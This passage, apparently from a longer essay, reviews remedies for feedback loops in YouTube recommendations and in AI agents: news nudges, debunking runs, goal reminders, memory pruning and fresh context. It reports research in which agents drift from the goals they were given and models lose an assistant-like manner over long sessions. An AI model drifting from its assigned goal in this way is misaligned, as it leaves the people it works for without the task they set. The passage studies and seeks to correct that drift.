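A test like this could also measure whether a remedy works. Researchers have tried some remedies on recommenders, and the results show that a remedy can fix one part of a loop and leave another unchanged.

In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) tried to change what YouTube recommends by adding news to people's viewing histories. They first tested this on 8,600 sock puppets that replayed the histories of 215 real users. Adding one news video raised the share of news in the recommendations to 1.27 times its earlier level, and adding 20 raised it to 2.9 times.

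They then recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users for a month-long trial and analysed the 1,188 who stayed active enough. For the middle two weeks, one group had a browser extension that played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes while the browser was open. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning outlet, two from centrist outlets and one from a right-leaning outlet. A second group instead saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change.

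| Share of news in the hidden-video group | Week 1, before | Weeks 2–3, during | Week 4, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 19.0% |
| Watched videos | 4.5% | 18.7% | 8.7% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Yu and colleagues estimate that these users watched about one more news video per active day than the control group during the nudge, and a quarter of a video more in the week after. The banner had no detectable effect. Recommendations also became less one-sided. For very conservative users, the average slant of recommendations fell from 0.35 to 0.24 on a scale where 0 is neutral, but they kept choosing videos well to the right of those YouTube recommended. The nudge didn't reduce YouTube use.

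The researchers describe a "reinforcing feedback loop" between recommendations and viewing, but their estimates suggest a weak one. A rise of one percentage point in the share of news recommended on one day was associated with a rise of 0.16 points in the share watched the next day. In the other direction, the rise was 0.02 points. The product is 0.0032, so a change in recommendations that goes through the viewer and back returns at about 0.3% of its original size. This calculation leaves out effects within a single day and any that persist in the system or the viewer without further input. Even so, the lasting rise in recommendations probably comes more from YouTube's memory of the added videos than from people's response to them.

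Watching more news had no measurable effect on affective polarization, political participation, belief in false claims or support for democratic norms. This part of the study is less convincing than the rest because the main analysis compared people by how much news they watched, which the researchers didn't assign at random, and the survey came after only two weeks of treatment.

A similar nudge might affect an agent's conclusions more, because an article added to an agent's context becomes part of the text the agent uses to produce its next output. The extension added balanced news to YouTube's log without making anybody watch it.

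### Undoing a misinformation bubble

*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) tested whether watching videos that contradict a feed can correct it. Bots watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it. The team ran this sequence ten times for each of five theories in March 2021 and scored each set of ten recommendations from −1 (all debunking) to 1 (all promoting).

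| Conspiracy theory | At the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

The promoting videos made the recommendations significantly worse for only two theories, 9/11 and vaccines. For 9/11, the share of recommended videos that promoted the theory rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13% after the debunking phase. The debunking videos significantly improved the recommendations for every theory except the moon landing, where no bubble had formed. No bubble formed in YouTube's search results for any of the five theories.

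For three of the theories, the recommendations ended up significantly better than they had been at the start. Tomlein and colleagues count this as a success, and for vaccine misinformation it surely is one. But it also suggests that the recommendations depended on what the bot had watched most recently, so an equally long run of videos promoting the theories might have undone the improvement. Switching to unrelated videos might have worked just as well, but the audit had no bots that did this. In the forgetting-time experiment, ordinary centrist videos were enough to clear the sidebar.

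Few conspiracy theorists would watch 40 debunking videos in a row, but a developer could also require an agent to read as many pages against its leading guess as for it. The agent might still not change its mind, since some of the models that Xiao and Yu tested found the counter-evidence and still gave the wrong answer.

### Reminding an agent of its goal

Restating the goal is the simplest remedy for agents. In the opinion equation, it strengthens *a*, the pull back to the starting point.

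Dongre and colleagues added reminders at the fourth and seventh turns of their simulated customer conversations. The reminders reduced Llama-3.1-8B's divergence from GPT-4.1 by up to 30% and lowered the estimated level at which it settled from 20.4 to 17.6. Quality ratings by another model rose by 0.2 to 0.6 on a five-point scale. In some cases, drift resumed after the reminder.

A reminder seems to work best when it matches what the agent has already been doing. Forceful wording kept trading agents on their original goal under outside pressure, but it failed for most models when Arike and colleagues had them pursue a temporary goal and then switch back. An agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its earlier actions, but after a temporary goal it has to act differently from how it has been acting. The clarifying sentence that helped GPT-5-mini sell its inherited stocks made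 little difference to most of the other models Menon and colleagues tested.

Ding and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder meant to restore an assistant-like manner in Claude Sonnet 5. The main reminder, about 78 tokens long, told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and showed it a short, plain answer. They also tried a placebo with the same structure that was about converting units.

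| Text added to the session | Average score, from 0 (drifted) to 3 (assistant-like) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Unit-conversion placebo | 2.00 |
| Reminder with an example | 2.91 |
| Instructions given twice, without an example | 2.99 |

The near-perfect scores are less impressive because one of the test questions asks for the model's favourite programming language just after a reminder that it has no such preferences. The placebo's effect is more interesting because it suggests that almost any brief, businesslike exchange partly resets the model's manner.

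A separate test required exact output formats that the reminder didn't mention. The model complied 82.1% of the time with nothing added, 95.0% right after the reminder and 97.1% right after the placebo. About 100 messages later, compliance was 85.4% with the reminder and 81.7% with the placebo, so most of the benefit had disappeared.

The team also tried restating the session's original goal, and the effect on the model's manner faded over a similar distance. This is weak evidence about whether restating the goal would keep an agent on task, since a goal such as fixing a bug doesn't specify how the model should talk about itself.

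### Pruning memory

Deleting saved records weakens carry-over. The difficulty is choosing which records to delete.

The safest rule in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues was to delete records the agent rarely retrieved. When the agents saved only records that passed a check against the right answer, this rule cut the hospital agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 and left its accuracy at 39%. It cut the network agent's memory from 860 records to 148 and lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. But the rule doesn't check whether a record is right. The note crediting the connection limit with fixing the slow website would survive, because the agent retrieves it every time the site slows down.

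*Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that targets failures directly. After every ten tasks, or when failures suddenly increase, the system groups the agent's recent failures, writes a short rule for each group and deletes the original records. Rules expire unless later experience supports them. The system improved performance by 7.6 to 11.9 points in three settings and stored about 30% less. "Retry loops", in which an agent finds a record of a failed approach and tries it again, had made up around 6% of all attempts, and the system cut them by about 93%. The software-engineering result, a rise from 40.0% to 49.1% of problems solved, comes from a simulation, not from agents fixing real code.

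In one long conversation where the agent had a natural error rate of 35%, the same method deleted 43% of the memory, and the agent finished 19.5 points below the ordinary version. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that a memory involved in a failure must have caused it. If the task is hard, good memories are present at many failures, and the system deletes them too.

Another of their tests shows that a sensible deletion rule can lose useful knowledge. The researchers gave one version of the system the correct list of outdated facts and had it discard every document that contained one. It scored 88.4% for consistency over time, while a version in which a language model saw the question and looked for conflicts scored 92.5%. The first version had discarded the documents that announced the updates, because they mentioned the old facts as well as the new ones.

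*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) describes the opposite precaution of protecting a memory from deletion once it has repeatedly proved useful, so that new entries don't crowd out good old ones. However, the agent judges whether a memory was useful, so the connection-limit note would become better protected each time it appeared to fix a slowdown.

### Fresh context and independent sources

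Restarting an agent without its notes removes everything it carried over, including what it needs. Ding and colleagues measured part of that loss at 25 points in coding work. Three models filled in the details of the next tool call more accurately after a session on the same task than after an unrelated session of equal length. The advantage nearly disappeared when the next work was on a different task. When missing or unreadable calls were counted as wrong, the advantage remained significant for only one of the three models.

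There is some evidence for the benefits too, since the agents that Wang, Panaganti and Zhou studied did better without guidance saved from earlier tasks. Where removing the record isn't practical, a better one may help. Arike and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini stayed closer to its goal when it continued from a record written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued from its own record, though most of the individual differences weren't statistically significant.

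None of these teams restarted an agent halfway through a task and compared it with a copy that kept its notes. They also didn't test the compromise of keeping the agent's observations and dropping its conclusions. The website agent would keep its response times, error messages and list of changed settings, but lose its guess, "probably the database". Separating the two may be hard, because the guess also determined which measurements the agent took.

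Supplying independent sources would avoid that problem, since someone other than the agent would choose what it reads. The agent would have more to read, much of it irrelevant, just as a recommender gets fewer clicks when it explores at random. The remedies that Dongre, Ding, Xiong, Chauhan and their colleagues tried on agents all work on the agent's instructions or its record, and none changes who picks the reading. Xiao, Wang and colleagues came closer when they replaced an agent's choice of medical documents with a random selection, but they were measuring the effect of selection, not trying to correct an agent that had already gone wrong. The independently supplied copies in the three-way comparison would test both this remedy and whether there is a loop.
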